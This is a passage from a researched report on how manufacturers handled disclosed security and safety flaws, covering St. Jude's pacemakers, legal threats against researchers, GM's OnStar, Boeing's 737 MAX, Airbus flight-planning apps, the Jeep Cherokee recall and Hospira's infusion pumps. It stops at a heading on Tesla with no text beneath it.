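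The lawsuit led to more testing of the devices. Muddy Waters hired the security consultancy Bishop Fox, whose team reported that it had confirmed MedSec's findings and had broken in with "relative ease". Nick Selby, a member of the team, told Sophos, a security company, that the transmitter and implants protected their messages with a 24-bit RSA key. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number, and a laptop can factor a 24-bit number almost instantly. He said St. Jude had also left a back door. Muddy Waters was paying for this work, so St. Jude could dismiss it more easily than a regulator's finding.

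On 9 January 2017, the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security confirmed a flaw in St. Jude's transmitter that could have let an attacker drain an implant's battery or possibly harm the patient. St. Jude released a correction the same day but still described such risks as "highly unlikely". None of the parties knew of any patient harmed by an attacker. The Christian Science Monitor's *A flawed medical device, a troubling response* notes that the agencies had confirmed only one of the alleged defects. Carson Block, the founder of Muddy Waters, said that a lasting repair would need new firmware (built-in software) in the implants themselves.

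In April of that year, the FDA criticised Abbott, which by then owned St. Jude, in a warning letter over its handling of cybersecurity risks, including findings from an outside assessment that St. Jude had commissioned. In August, Abbott began recalling about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States to install new firmware. Patients kept their implants but had to visit a clinic for the update.

The recall supports MedSec's broad claim that the implants needed better protection, but it does not show who was right about the demonstrations. Michigan's researchers could have been right about the error messages even though the transmitter and implants had other flaws.

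Joshua Corman, a medical-device security specialist at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told The Christian Science Monitor that most disclosures should take about 60 days to reach some clarity. The St. Jude disclosure took about five months, which he blamed partly on the lawyers and the hostility between the two sides. The 60-day figure is one expert's estimate, and nobody knows how quickly St. Jude would have responded to a private report.

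### The argument over the short sale

Critics of MedSec's trade objected that patients learned their implants might be dangerous before anyone could offer a repair, and that a frightened patient might refuse a device that was much more likely to save a life than to be attacked. The FDA told patients to keep using their devices. Critics also objected that a short seller earns more when the news is more alarming, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. Corman worried that manufacturers, which had begun to cooperate with researchers, might now stop. In remarks that Sophos quotes, he warned that medical devices would stay unsafe if those relationships suffered.

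MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, told Sophos that the company wanted to warn patients without revealing the details and to force St. Jude to act. Selby said that Bone felt St. Jude had ignored earlier attempts to coordinate disclosures and fixes. Selby also thought the trade gave researchers some reason to be careful, because those who bet on their findings need to be completely accurate. Chris Wysopal, of the software security company Veracode, gave Reuters a more commercial explanation (Pierson, Ablan and colleagues, 2016). He said that a researcher who gives a finding to the manufacturer for free gets it fixed, but "you don't get any money for your work".

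Bug bounties also pay researchers, so payment alone cannot be the objection. But a bounty normally pays for a valid report that the company can use, whereas a short sale pays when investors become alarmed, whether or not anyone repairs the product. A history of neglected reports would justify bypassing St. Jude, but it would not by itself justify going to investors, because MedSec could have taken the findings to the FDA, which had the power to act on them. The warning letter makes MedSec's distrust of St. Jude look more reasonable than it did in August 2016, although the FDA's later response also suggests that a private report to the agency might have worked.

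### The law behind the threats

Volkswagen relied on the law of confidence and St. Jude mainly on defamation, but manufacturers can base a threatening letter on many other laws. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) covers computer crime, copyright and contract law, among others.

One of the best-known legal threats to researchers in the United States comes from copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits people from bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Legislators had films and music in mind, but the section also covers copyrighted software. A car owner may therefore break the law by defeating the encryption on the car's brake software, even without copying the software for anyone else. Some years before its dispute with Boeing, IOActive tried to report flaws to a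 lock maker, which replied through lawyers who mentioned the DMCA, according to Dark Reading's *Vulnerability Disclosure Deja Vu*.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions. In 2015 the Librarian granted one for good-faith security research that included cars and some medical devices. Carmakers had opposed including vehicles, arguing that it could make cars less safe. The BSA, the software industry's trade association, also objected. It argued that supporters had produced very little evidence that the law was stopping anyone from doing research, and that almost all software companies already had processes for working with outsiders.

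The exemption came up for renewal again in 2026. Disclose.io, a group that promotes legal protection for researchers, reported in *Policy Pulse* (2026) that four petitioners wanted to keep it. One was MEMA, the association of vehicle suppliers, whose members make many of the parts that researchers test. As of early September, nobody had filed an objection, and Disclose.io expected a simple renewal. Suppliers may want the exemption for their own work on other companies' systems, so MEMA's support doesn't show that carmakers have changed their minds. Officials have refused a separate exemption for AI research.

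The exemption covers only the DMCA. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue. It matters most when the computer belongs to somebody else. Curry had bought the Impreza, but he did not own Subaru's website. The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, and in 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a manufacturer from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

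Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no specific defence for good-faith research. According to Disclose.io's *Above the Parapets* (2026), the government committed in late 2025 to revise the act. A cross-party group in the House of Lords has proposed an amendment that would only require a minister to report within 12 months on whether researchers need such a defence. *Policy Pulse* found that a Lords committee had held two sittings in early September 2026 without reaching the amendment.

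None of these reforms deals with contracts. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) write in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* that the researchers they heard from named contract law as a risk far more often than any hacking statute. A product's terms of use may forbid testing the product or publishing the results, and a researcher usually has to accept those terms to use it. A company can remove much of this risk itself by offering a safe harbour.

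### Do legal threats deter research?

BSA had a point about the evidence in 2015, which was mostly anecdotal. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) sought better evidence in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*. They had four established researchers ask 75 technology companies for permission to test a product. Only 15 agreed. Of those, only two set no conditions, and four wanted editorial control over the published report.

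Among the companies whose responses could be compared, 13 of 33 gave permission to the university researchers, but only 2 of 20 gave it to the independent ones. Each group had only two people, so some of the difference may reflect their personal reputations. Three other researchers agreed to take part in the study by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues but then withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from companies.

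The same team surveyed 110 vulnerability researchers. Twenty-two per cent had received a legal threat over their work, although only two had been defendants in court. More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had led them to avoid studying a particular product. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly that legal concerns had deterred them as they were, on average, to agree strongly with four other reasons, such as a lack of time or data. One respondent had kept a vulnerability secret for a decade. The team had invited 1,369 people, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

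Threats seem less effective once the work exists. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, about half of whom had received a legal threat. Of those threatened, 63% did not retract or change their work. In some of the other cases, an employer made the decision because it did not want to risk a lawsuit. Yet 44% of all respondents said fear of threats, which could include threats from criminals, had affected what they did. Doe and Whittaker recruited volunteers online, so neither percentage describes the whole profession.

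The two surveys are consistent if fear mostly deters researchers before they have anything to retract. Interviews support that reading. In *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States who had faced legal risks, covering 130 projects and incidents. Some had abandoned projects or cancelled talks, while others had carried on. Because the study included only people with such experiences, it cannot show how common they are. All three studies probably miss some people whom threats drove out of the field, so they could understate the harm as well as exaggerate it.

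Some interviewees had found vulnerabilities and told nobody, not even the manufacturer, because they feared legal consequences. Three said that strangers had offered them "life-changing money" for their unreported flaws and their silence. One said they had turned the offer down, and that the money could have moved a whole family to a better neighbourhood.

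## When did manufacturers fix flaws without telling anyone?

The team that took control of a Chevrolet Impala in 2010 kept quiet to protect drivers, because General Motors (GM) had no repair ready and publishing the method might have helped an attacker. GM took almost five years to complete the repair and did not announce it. Boeing also kept a fault in the 737 MAX to itself, although no attacker could have used it.

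### General Motors' OnStar, 2010 to 2015

OnStar connects GM cars to the mobile phone network. Researchers led by Stefan Savage at the University of California San Diego and Yoshi Kohno at the University of Washington broke into a 2009 Impala by phoning its OnStar computer, according to Techdirt's *It Only Took GM Five Years To Patch Dangerous Vulnerability*. They could then track the car, apply its brakes at high speed or disable them. UW CSE, Kohno's department, quotes team member Karl Koscher as saying, "We basically had complete control of the car except the steering." Millions of GM vehicles had the same eighth-generation OnStar computer.

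Cluley's *Millions of General Motors' cars were vulnerable to hackers* (2015) reports that the team warned GM in the spring of 2010. The team also told NHTSA, according to SC Media's *Five years later, GM patches OnStar flaw that allowed remote control*. The researchers published papers on the attack in 2010 and 2011, but Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability* reports that they left out the make of car and some details so that nobody could copy it. Koscher told reporters that the team had not thought the car industry was ready to fix the flaw quickly. When the researchers demonstrated the attack for the television programme 60 Minutes, they covered the car's logos with masking tape, but a car blog still recognised the Impala.

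GM corrected the flaws in later versions of OnStar, which helped people who bought new cars. For the cars already on the road, GM and the phone company Verizon tried in 2011 to stop the OnStar computer from connecting to any internet address except GM's own servers. That could have contained the hazard without changing the cars, but Softpedia reports that it failed, for reasons GM did not explain. In late 2014, the researchers could still take over the Impala in a demonstration for the TV program 60 Minutes.

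From November 2014 until early 2015, GM sent an over-the-air update to millions of vehicles without announcing it. The public learned of it from Wired in September 2015. The remote update surprised the researchers, who had assumed that dealers would have to update the cars one at a time. Jeff Massimilla, GM's head of product cybersecurity, told Wired that the company had found a way to update a system "not necessarily designed" for it. He also said that five years earlier GM "was not structured optimally to fully address the concern".

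That explanation is plausible, since few carmakers had anyone responsible for hacking in 2010. GM also told Wired that it had fixed a flaw in its OnStar phone app within two days in July 2015, although a phone app is much easier to update than a five-year-old car. But emptywheel's blog post *Another Reason GM May Have Come Around to CISA* (the information-sharing bill, not the cybersecurity agency) adds context that Massimilla left out. By November 2014, GM was in serious trouble for delaying a recall over faulty ignitions, and its Impala was about to appear on television again. Better organisation may have enabled GM to make the update, but the ignition scandal also gave it a reason to hurry.

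If GM's account is right, the update passes the first two tests of a genuine fix, because it removed the hazard and reached the cars without any action by their owners. It fails the third because GM did not tell them. It probably fails the fourth too, because the researchers had not known that such an update was possible and so are unlikely to have checked it before GM sent it out.

### The 737 MAX's missing warning, 2017 to 2018

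An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of the nose to measure this angle. Boeing's design called for a cockpit message, "AOA DISAGREE", whenever the two sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, meaning at least one was wrong. The message was standard equipment. Airlines could also pay extra for a dial showing the angle, but fewer than one in five aircraft had it.

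A repair for a different fault disabled the message. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how this happened. In 2015 Boeing noticed that the message could appear even when the software had already detected that a sensor's data was invalid. Its supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, changed the software so that the message appeared only if the dial was on display. As a result, the message could never appear on aircraft without the dial. Boeing tested the change, saw that it had fixed the original fault, and accepted the software.

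Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. It reviewed the problem internally and concluded that the missing message did not affect safety. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed that the correction could wait for a software release planned for 2020. In October one employee argued for telling pilots what they might be missing, writing, "I still think we need a bulletin." A colleague recommended a more routine notice, which Boeing drafted but never sent.

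In August 2018 Boeing gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that described the message as working. The message was not working on Lion Air's aircraft, or on about 200 others that Boeing had delivered by the end of October.

After both crashes, Boeing still maintained that the message did not matter much. In a May 2019 statement, which ASDNews (2019) reprinted, it said that the message and the dial "provide supplemental information only". Pilots relied mainly on other instruments, such as those for speed and altitude. In February 2019, the FAA had also concluded that the missing message was not an unsafe condition. Its acting head, Dan Elwell, later told Congress that the message nevertheless had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design.

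Being right about the message would not justify Boeing's silence, because a pilot who has read the manual and sees no warning will reasonably conclude that the sensors agree. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told the committee, "I am not sure why we didn't notify the customers of that."

### MCAS and the decision to keep flying, 2018 to 2020

The angle-of-attack sensors mattered more on the MAX than pilots knew. A program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when it calculated that the angle of attack was too steep, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a change that let MCAS operate at lower speeds. A few hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote that the program operated only "WAY outside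 of the normal operating envelope". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether he knew about the speed change. The FAA agreed, and most MAX pilots never heard of MCAS.

On 28 October 2018, mechanics fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees. MCAS activated on the next flight, and the crew regained control after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the motor that was pushing the nose down. The captain reported a problem but did not mention cutting the power. The next day, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. With a working AOA DISAGREE message, the first crew and the mechanics could have traced the problem to the sensor. Indonesian investigators concluded that the missing message made it harder for pilots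 to understand what was happening. But the first crew saw other warnings, so the message might not have changed the outcome.

Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the next day. Both gave instructions for what to do if bad sensor data pushed the nose down, but neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the missing disagree alert until then, according to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019). On 10 November, after many airlines had asked for information, Boeing sent them a description of MCAS.

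Later that month, Boeing officials met with the union that represents American Airlines' pilots. They said new software might be ready in about six weeks, and that trained pilots were part of the system and could deal with a failure. A union official objected that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

On 3 December the FAA estimated that if Boeing never corrected MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes during its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people, even with the emergency directive in force. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which it expected to be ready by July 2019.

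The decision carried less risk than the figure of 15 crashes suggests, because that figure assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and only a few hundred were flying. If the risk was the same for every aircraft in every year, the chance of a crash before July was a few per cent. That is still very high for an airliner, and the estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly when MCAS failed. If only 90 did, the expected number of crashes would be about ten times higher.

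Boeing had evidence against that assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance allowed four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but found no record of telling the FAA. The agency therefore had to estimate how pilots would react without a test result that might have changed its estimate.

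The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA had broadly followed its process for assessing risk after an accident, according to HSToday. But the process was weak. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the guidance was ten years old and that the FAA lacked measurable data on human reactions.

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft after the Lion Air crash. On 10 March 2019, before the new software was finished, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people on board. China, Britain, France and other countries grounded the MAX within two days. The FAA did not ground the MAX until 13 March, when Boeing showed that the two crashed aircraft had moved in similar ways and that a part from the Ethiopian wreckage was in the position that allowed MCAS to activate.

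The repair took another 20 months. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that investigators identified seven safety issues, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the tail. It also records that Boeing redesigned the software to use both of the aircraft's flight control computers at once. Boeing says pilots can now always overcome MCAS by pulling back on the control column. According to Aviation Today (2020), the FAA also required wiring changes, a test of the sensors and a working AOA DISAGREE message on every aircraft. The FAA (2020) published its proposed order for public comment in August 2020, and the final version that November required airlines to make the changes before flying the aircraft again.

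Boeing's handling of the missing message in 2017 fails all four tests of a genuine fix. The warnings of November 2018 gave pilots some notice but left the hazard in place. The 2020 redesign does far better because it changed the dangerous software, applied to every aircraft before it could fly, and was public. Foreign regulators and independent panels also took part in the investigation that led to it, but the outside checking still had a flaw. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The 2018 estimate had also depended on pilots' reaction time.

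### Airbus Flysmart+, 2022 to 2024

Pilots use tablets to calculate the thrust they need for take-off and the runway length they need to land. Flysmart+ Manager, an iPad app from the Airbus subsidiary NAVBLUE, downloads the data for these calculations. The British security company Pen Test Partners found that the app did not require encrypted connections, as Munro (2024) describes in *Hacking Electronic Flight Bags. Airbus NAVBLUE Flysmart+ Manager*. Munro, who founded the company, suspects that a developer had switched off this protection to help one airline, but the change affected every user.

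Airlines often put their crews in the same hotels, and pilots update the app about once a month. An attacker on the hotel's Wi-Fi could intercept an update and change the listed length of a runway or the figures for an engine. The crew might then use too little thrust and run off the end of the runway. Munro thinks airlines' usual cross-checks would probably miss the change. The attacker would still have to be on the right network when a pilot downloaded an update.

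Pen Test Partners reported the flaw on 28 June 2022. Airbus acknowledged the report the next day. On 25 July it confirmed that it had reproduced the problem and promised a fix by the end of the year. In February 2023 Pen Test Partners asked whether the fix had gone out. Airbus replied on 26 May that it had told customers about a "mitigation measure". The researchers presented their findings at a security conference in August and an industry meeting in September. In October Airbus asked for one change to their planned article, and they agreed. They published it on 1 February 2024, 19 months after their first report.

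Airbus and Pen Test Partners did well on notice, because airlines heard about the repair before the public could read about the attack. Munro says the flaw is closed, and Dark Reading's *Crucial Airline Flight Planning App Open to Interception Risks* (2024) also says NAVBLUE fixed it in 2023. The other tests are harder to judge because Munro's timeline does not mention a retest or say how many airlines had applied the measure.

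Airbus was much less cooperative about another of its flight-planning apps. Pen Test Partners' *Airbus Navblue Flysmart LPC-NG issues* (2024) reports that this app did not check whether anyone had altered its data. In one test, the researchers added 1,000 metres to a Heathrow runway in the data and deleted the nearby obstacles. A crew that trusted the result and abandoned take-off at the last safe moment would have run 666 metres past the end of the real runway.

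The researchers reported this in April 2021. Airbus answered that airlines were responsible for securing their tablets, that an attacker would have to tamper with two of them, and that any correction would be a "product improvement". After three years, Pen Test Partners went to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose guidance already called for a check on the data. Airbus fixed the app less than two weeks after EASA became involved. Airbus had some reason to treat this flaw as less urgent than the one in Flysmart+, because an attacker needed physical access to the tablet. But since the repair was so quick, the three-year delay was probably unnecessary.

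### Does silence protect anyone?

Manufacturers have the strongest case for silence while a dangerous flaw has no fix. Attackers can use a public notice to find the flaw, and users may be able to do little about it. In 2010 a warning about OnStar might have led owners to disconnect a system that could call for help after a crash. No attack on a driver came to light in the following five years, so the secrecy may have worked, although an attack could have been mistaken for an ordinary fault, as with Medtronic's pumps.

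This argument became much weaker once GM had updated the cars, because skilled attackers can often find a flaw by comparing the old software with the new, even if the maker doesn't announce it. GM's silence did less harm than it would have if owners had needed to install the update themselves, but it meant they couldn't check that their own cars had received it.

On the 737 MAX there was no attacker to hide the flaw from, because the danger came from a faulty sensor. The FAA's worry about confusing pilots was more serious, since a pilot in a diving aircraft needs a short procedure and has no time for an explanation of the software. But pilots can study a system before they fly, and MCAS was unfamiliar only because Boeing had asked to leave it out of the manual. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that an MCAS failure looked different from the problem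 the emergency procedure was written for. Without an explanation of MCAS, pilots would take longer to recognise what was happening.

Better notice might not have saved the Ethiopian aircraft. Boeing had described MCAS to airlines four months earlier, and newspapers around the world had written about it, but a warning cannot replace a repair when pilots have only seconds to act. Earlier and fuller disclosure could have given the FAA, airlines and unions stronger grounds to insist on a repair before the planes carried more passengers. The 2012 simulator result would have been especially useful to them.

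The Flysmart+ case suggests a better approach, in which the maker warns the people who can act before it tells everyone else. Once Airbus had reproduced the flaw in July 2022, it could have advised airlines to update the app only on networks they trusted, without revealing much to an attacker. Munro's timeline shows no message to airlines until the following May, although Airbus may have sent one without telling the researchers.

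A manufacturer also has a conflict of interest in deciding alone how long to keep a flaw secret, because a notice that might alarm its customers would also embarrass the company. Boeing's staff judged the missing message unimportant, and the airlines had no chance to disagree. Telling a regulator in confidence helps only if the regulator acts. EASA got a repair within two weeks, but NHTSA had known about the OnStar flaw since 2010, and millions of cars remained vulnerable for more than four years.

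Savage told Wired that he would now reconsider the decision to shield GM from public pressure. In August 2015 his team showed that it could hijack cars through a gadget that drivers plugged into their dashboards for insurance. This time the researchers named every company whose flaws they had exploited.

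## What triggered recalls, and did they reach the products in use?

On 21 July 2015, a few weeks before Savage's team named the companies behind the insurance gadget, Wired described how two researchers had taken control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while one of the magazine's writers was driving it. The researchers were Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of IOActive. They disabled the Jeep's transmission on a motorway near St. Louis as a truck came up behind, according to Fortune (2015). The writer had agreed to take part but was badly frightened. Two days after the article appeared, the Jeep's maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

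A magazine article helped force the recall, but Fiat Chrysler had known about the weakness for 18 months and had released a repair five days before the article appeared.

*IOActive Remote Car Hacking* (Miller and Valasek, 2015) describes how an attacker could get into the Jeep's computers through its radio, which connected to the internet over Sprint's mobile phone network. The radio had an open port, a numbered channel through which a computer accepts messages, and it ran commands that arrived there without checking who had sent them. An attacker could use the port to reprogram a second chip, connected to the network that carries messages between the engine, brakes and steering, and then send false messages to those parts from anywhere in the United States. Some of the most dangerous messages worked only at low speed, because most of the car's computers reject a mechanic's test commands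 above 5 to 10 miles an hour.

### Eighteen months at Fiat Chrysler

Fiat Chrysler's American company, FCA US (2015), told NHTSA in a chronology submitted with the recall that a third party had found the open port in January 2014 during a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a product. The radio's supplier, Harman, immediately began working on a correction, and factories started putting it into new 2015 models in July 2014.

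Owners of 2013 and 2014 models waited another year. Fiat Chrysler developed further corrections against short-range attacks, added them to new cars in January and July 2015, and then combined all the corrections into a single update for older cars. This spared owners several rounds of updates, but they didn't get the first correction until the last one was ready.

Meanwhile, Miller and Valasek were sending the company their own findings. In October 2014 they reported that the service behind the port was exposed. In March 2015 they reported that they could reprogram the second chip, and said they would present their work at two conferences in August. In May they reported that an attacker could reach the port over the mobile network as well as over Wi-Fi. Fiat Chrysler's chronology mentions none of these reports.

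The May report made the flaw much more serious because it showed that an attacker could reach the car from farther away than Wi-Fi allows. If the January 2014 test found only the Wi-Fi route, Fiat Chrysler's slow start is easier to defend, but the chronology does not show whether it did. Still, the company thought the open port was worth closing on its production lines in 2014, and the cars it had already sold had the same open port.

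On 14 July 2015, a Fiat Chrysler committee approved a free update and letters to owners. The next day the company told NHTSA that it would issue a service bulletin, which tells dealers how to make a repair, and on 16 July it released the update as a "product improvement action". (Airbus used nearly the same phrase about its flight-planning app.) On 21 July, the day of the Wired article, NHTSA asked for a safety recall instead. On 23 July the committee decided that the vulnerability was not a defect under the law but agreed to the recall.

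The article therefore cannot have prompted the update, although the coming conference talks might have. The article is a more plausible cause of the recall, but there are other possible causes. NHTSA received Miller and Valasek's paper on 20 July, according to its *ODI Resume* (2015), so the agency may have acted on the technical evidence. Fiat Chrysler was also in a poor position to refuse a recall. The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, was pursuing the company for failing to carry out 23 other recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

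Fiat Chrysler never conceded that there was a defect. In the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015) that it filed with NHTSA, the company estimated that none of the recalled vehicles had a defect. It also wrote that exploiting the flaw had required physical access to a vehicle. Miller and Valasek did need a Jeep to develop the attack, but they did not need to touch a victim's car to carry it out. In *Important Safety Recall*, its letter to owners, FCA US nevertheless wrote that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists". This was probably standard wording for a recall letter, because the company still denied a defect in the 2017 version of the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*.

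Fiat Chrysler's denial made little difference to drivers, because the company offered them the same free repair either way. It could keep its legal position and still run the recall.

### The network block and the USB drives

Sprint, the phone company, provided the quickest protection. It tested a block on the open port in one market on 22 July and applied it nationwide the next day, without owners having to do anything. GM and Verizon had tried something similar for OnStar in 2011, but it failed.

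Fiat Chrysler's own dates show that the block did not cover the whole country until two days after NHTSA asked for a recall. In its chronology, however, the company stressed that NHTSA had made the request even though the block had eliminated the known long-range risk.

The block reduced the danger, but an attacker within about 30 metres could still use the car's Wi-Fi, although Fiat Chrysler estimated that only 3% of owners subscribed to the hotspot. Miller and Valasek pointed out that an attacker could also use a femtocell, a small base station, placed near the car. According to *Chrysler (fca Us, Llc)*, a summary of the recall, the block may not have covered every vehicle.

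Even so, the block removed most of the danger without any change to the cars, and it took two days to test and apply. Fiat Chrysler knew by May at the latest that the port was reachable over Sprint's network. If the company had asked Sprint for the block then, drivers would have had this protection about two months earlier, and the reporter's Jeep might have been much harder to attack.

The permanent repair was the software update. Owners could install it themselves from a USB drive that Fiat Chrysler posted to them, or have a dealer install it free in about half an hour. The letters started going out on 25 August 2015. Sending software by post is risky because a criminal could send a convincing imitation. NHTSA later asked the company how the radio checked that an update came from an authorised source.

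NHTSA asked that question as part of a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall is working, which it opened the day after the recall. The agency wanted to know whether the repair was effective, whether the cars had other vulnerabilities and whether Harman had sold similar radios to other carmakers. In a letter that September, NHTSA (2015) demanded the reports of all penetration tests on the cars, including tests made between the start of production and the recall. It also asked how Fiat Chrysler would detect and record an attack, which mattered because the company had given assurance that it knew of none.

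NHTSA closed the inquiry in 2016. According to SC Magazine, the agency found that the radios Harman had sold to other companies were not vulnerable. It also looked into 30 complaints from consumers who believed someone had exploited the flaw in other vehicles, but could not confirm any.

Miller and Valasek scanned the Jeep's radio before and after the update. The first scan found eight open ports, and the second found all eight blocked. They wrote that they had not studied the update extensively. In 2016 they reported new attacks on the Jeep that required physical access, and said the updated software was unlikely to stop these attacks, according to SecurityWeek. Fiat Chrysler, which by then had a bug bounty program, replied that the work would have qualified for a reward if they had not published it first.

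The new attacks show the limits of fixing one entry point at a time, but they do not show that the recall failed, since it was meant to stop wireless access. The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) calls updates "necessary but insufficient" and advises carmakers to isolate critical systems from the radio, or at least limit access to them.

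### How many vehicles got the update

Before the recall, a Fiat Chrysler spokesperson would not tell Fortune how many owners had received the update. The recall required the company to report the numbers to the regulator, which made them public. The counts below come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), and the last column shows the vehicles remedied as a share of those recalled.

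| Report filed | Vehicles recalled | Vehicles remedied | Share remedied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October 2015 | 1,416,376 | 537,305 | 37.9% |
| January 2016 | 1,416,376 | 967,732 | 68.3% |
| April 2016 | 1,416,709 | 1,058,533 | 74.7% |
| July 2016 | 1,416,709 | 1,134,759 | 80.1% |
| October 2016 | 1,416,709 | 1,359,882 | 96.0% |
| January 2017 | 1,416,709 | 1,391,145 | 98.2% |
| July 2017 | 1,416,832 | 1,397,612 | 98.6% |

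The final share is very high for a repair that required owners to plug in a USB drive or visit a dealer, but 19,220 vehicles were still left without the update. Fiat Chrysler listed 2,770 vehicles whose owners it could not reach and 2,117 that had been scrapped, stolen or exported. Progress was slow in the first year, and one vehicle in five still lacked the update at the end of it.

These figures need caution because "remedied" includes vehicles that needed no repair when inspected and vehicles returned to inventory. The total remedied also rose by 225,123 between July and October 2016, almost three times the previous quarter's increase. A smaller recall for the same kind of flaw had a similar jump. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-508* (2016) covers 7,810 vehicles and shows the share remedied rising from 82% to 96% in the same three months. The two jumps probably had a common cause,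 such as a new round of reminders, an easier way to install the update or a change in how Fiat Chrysler counted. The company certainly revised its records, because the number of vehicles listed as scrapped, stolen or exported fell from 7,603 in the first report to 2,117 in the last, although scrapped vehicles should have stayed in that count.

### Jeep and OnStar compared

GM took almost five years to finish repairing OnStar after researchers reported the flaw. Fiat Chrysler released its update 18 months after the penetration test and nine months after Miller and Valasek's first report. The obvious difference is that Miller and Valasek named the Jeep, while Savage and Kohno's team withheld the make of their Impala. Insurance Journal's *Staged Hacking Shows Vulnerability of Connected Vehicles* (2015) makes this comparison and describes the anonymous demonstration as "putting less pressure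 on the industry".

But the two cases differ in too many other ways to attribute the different outcomes to publicity alone. GM had no repair ready in 2010, so a recall that year would have given dealers nothing to install. By July 2015, Fiat Chrysler had a finished update, and NHTSA only had to change how the company delivered it. Fiat Chrysler was also in trouble over earlier recalls by then, whereas GM's ignition scandal did not come until 2014.

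The months from November 2014 are a slightly better comparison because GM had a working update by then, so the lack of a repair cannot explain why there was no public recall. Perhaps nobody asked for one because the public did not know which cars were vulnerable, but NHTSA's attitude to hacking may also have changed during 2015.

GM's remote update was a better way to deliver a fix than the Jeep recall, which had left more than 60% of the vehicles unrepaired after three months. But Jeep owners knew about the problem and could check that they had the repair. A recall carried out by remote update has both advantages.

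### A pump that hospitals were told to stop using

Less than two weeks after the Jeep recall, the FDA took the more drastic step of strongly encouraging hospitals to switch from Hospira's Symbiq to other pumps as soon as possible, as the American Hospital Association (2015) told its members. The Symbiq is an infusion pump, which delivers fluids and drugs to patients at a controlled rate. Hospira and an independent researcher had confirmed that someone could reach the pump through a hospital's network and change the dose, though the FDA knew of no such attack. The law firm Snell & Wilmer titled its report on the alert *FDA Issues Unprecedented Alert Over Medical Device Cyber Security Risk*.

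The warning grew out of research on a different pump, Hospira's LifeCare model. Billy Rios, who later helped build the app that could command Medtronic's insulin pumps, had found flaws in it. Government coordinators had been working on those flaws with Hospira since May 2014, according to CISA's *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities*. Rios then found similar flaws in the Plum A+ pump, and Hospira itself identified vulnerabilities in the Symbiq. Another researcher, Kyle Kamke, found one more, according to ICS-CERT's *Hospira Plum A+ and Symbiq Infusion Systems Vulnerabilities*. Hospira deserves some credit for looking beyond the pump in the first report, as CISA now advises companies to do.

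Hospira objected that an attacker would first have to get through the hospital's firewalls. That was a reasonable point about the likelihood of an attack, but relying on firewalls made the pump's safety depend on how well each hospital ran its network.

The Symbiq case is limited evidence of the FDA's power, because Hospira had already retired the pump on 31 May for unrelated reasons. According to SecurityWeek, Hospira expected to have the Symbiq off the market by the end of the year and offered hospitals a software update to reduce the risk until then. The FDA was therefore asking hospitals to speed up a replacement already under way. Hospitals using the other two models got advice on how to reduce the risk. A regulator would probably find it much harder to advise against a pump that a company still wanted to sell and that hospitals could not easily replace.

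The FDA's advice reached hospitals, but it is unknown whether they stopped using Symbiq pumps on patients. There seems to be no public count of how many pumps they withdrew, or how quickly.

### Tesla's remote updates, 2021 to 2026

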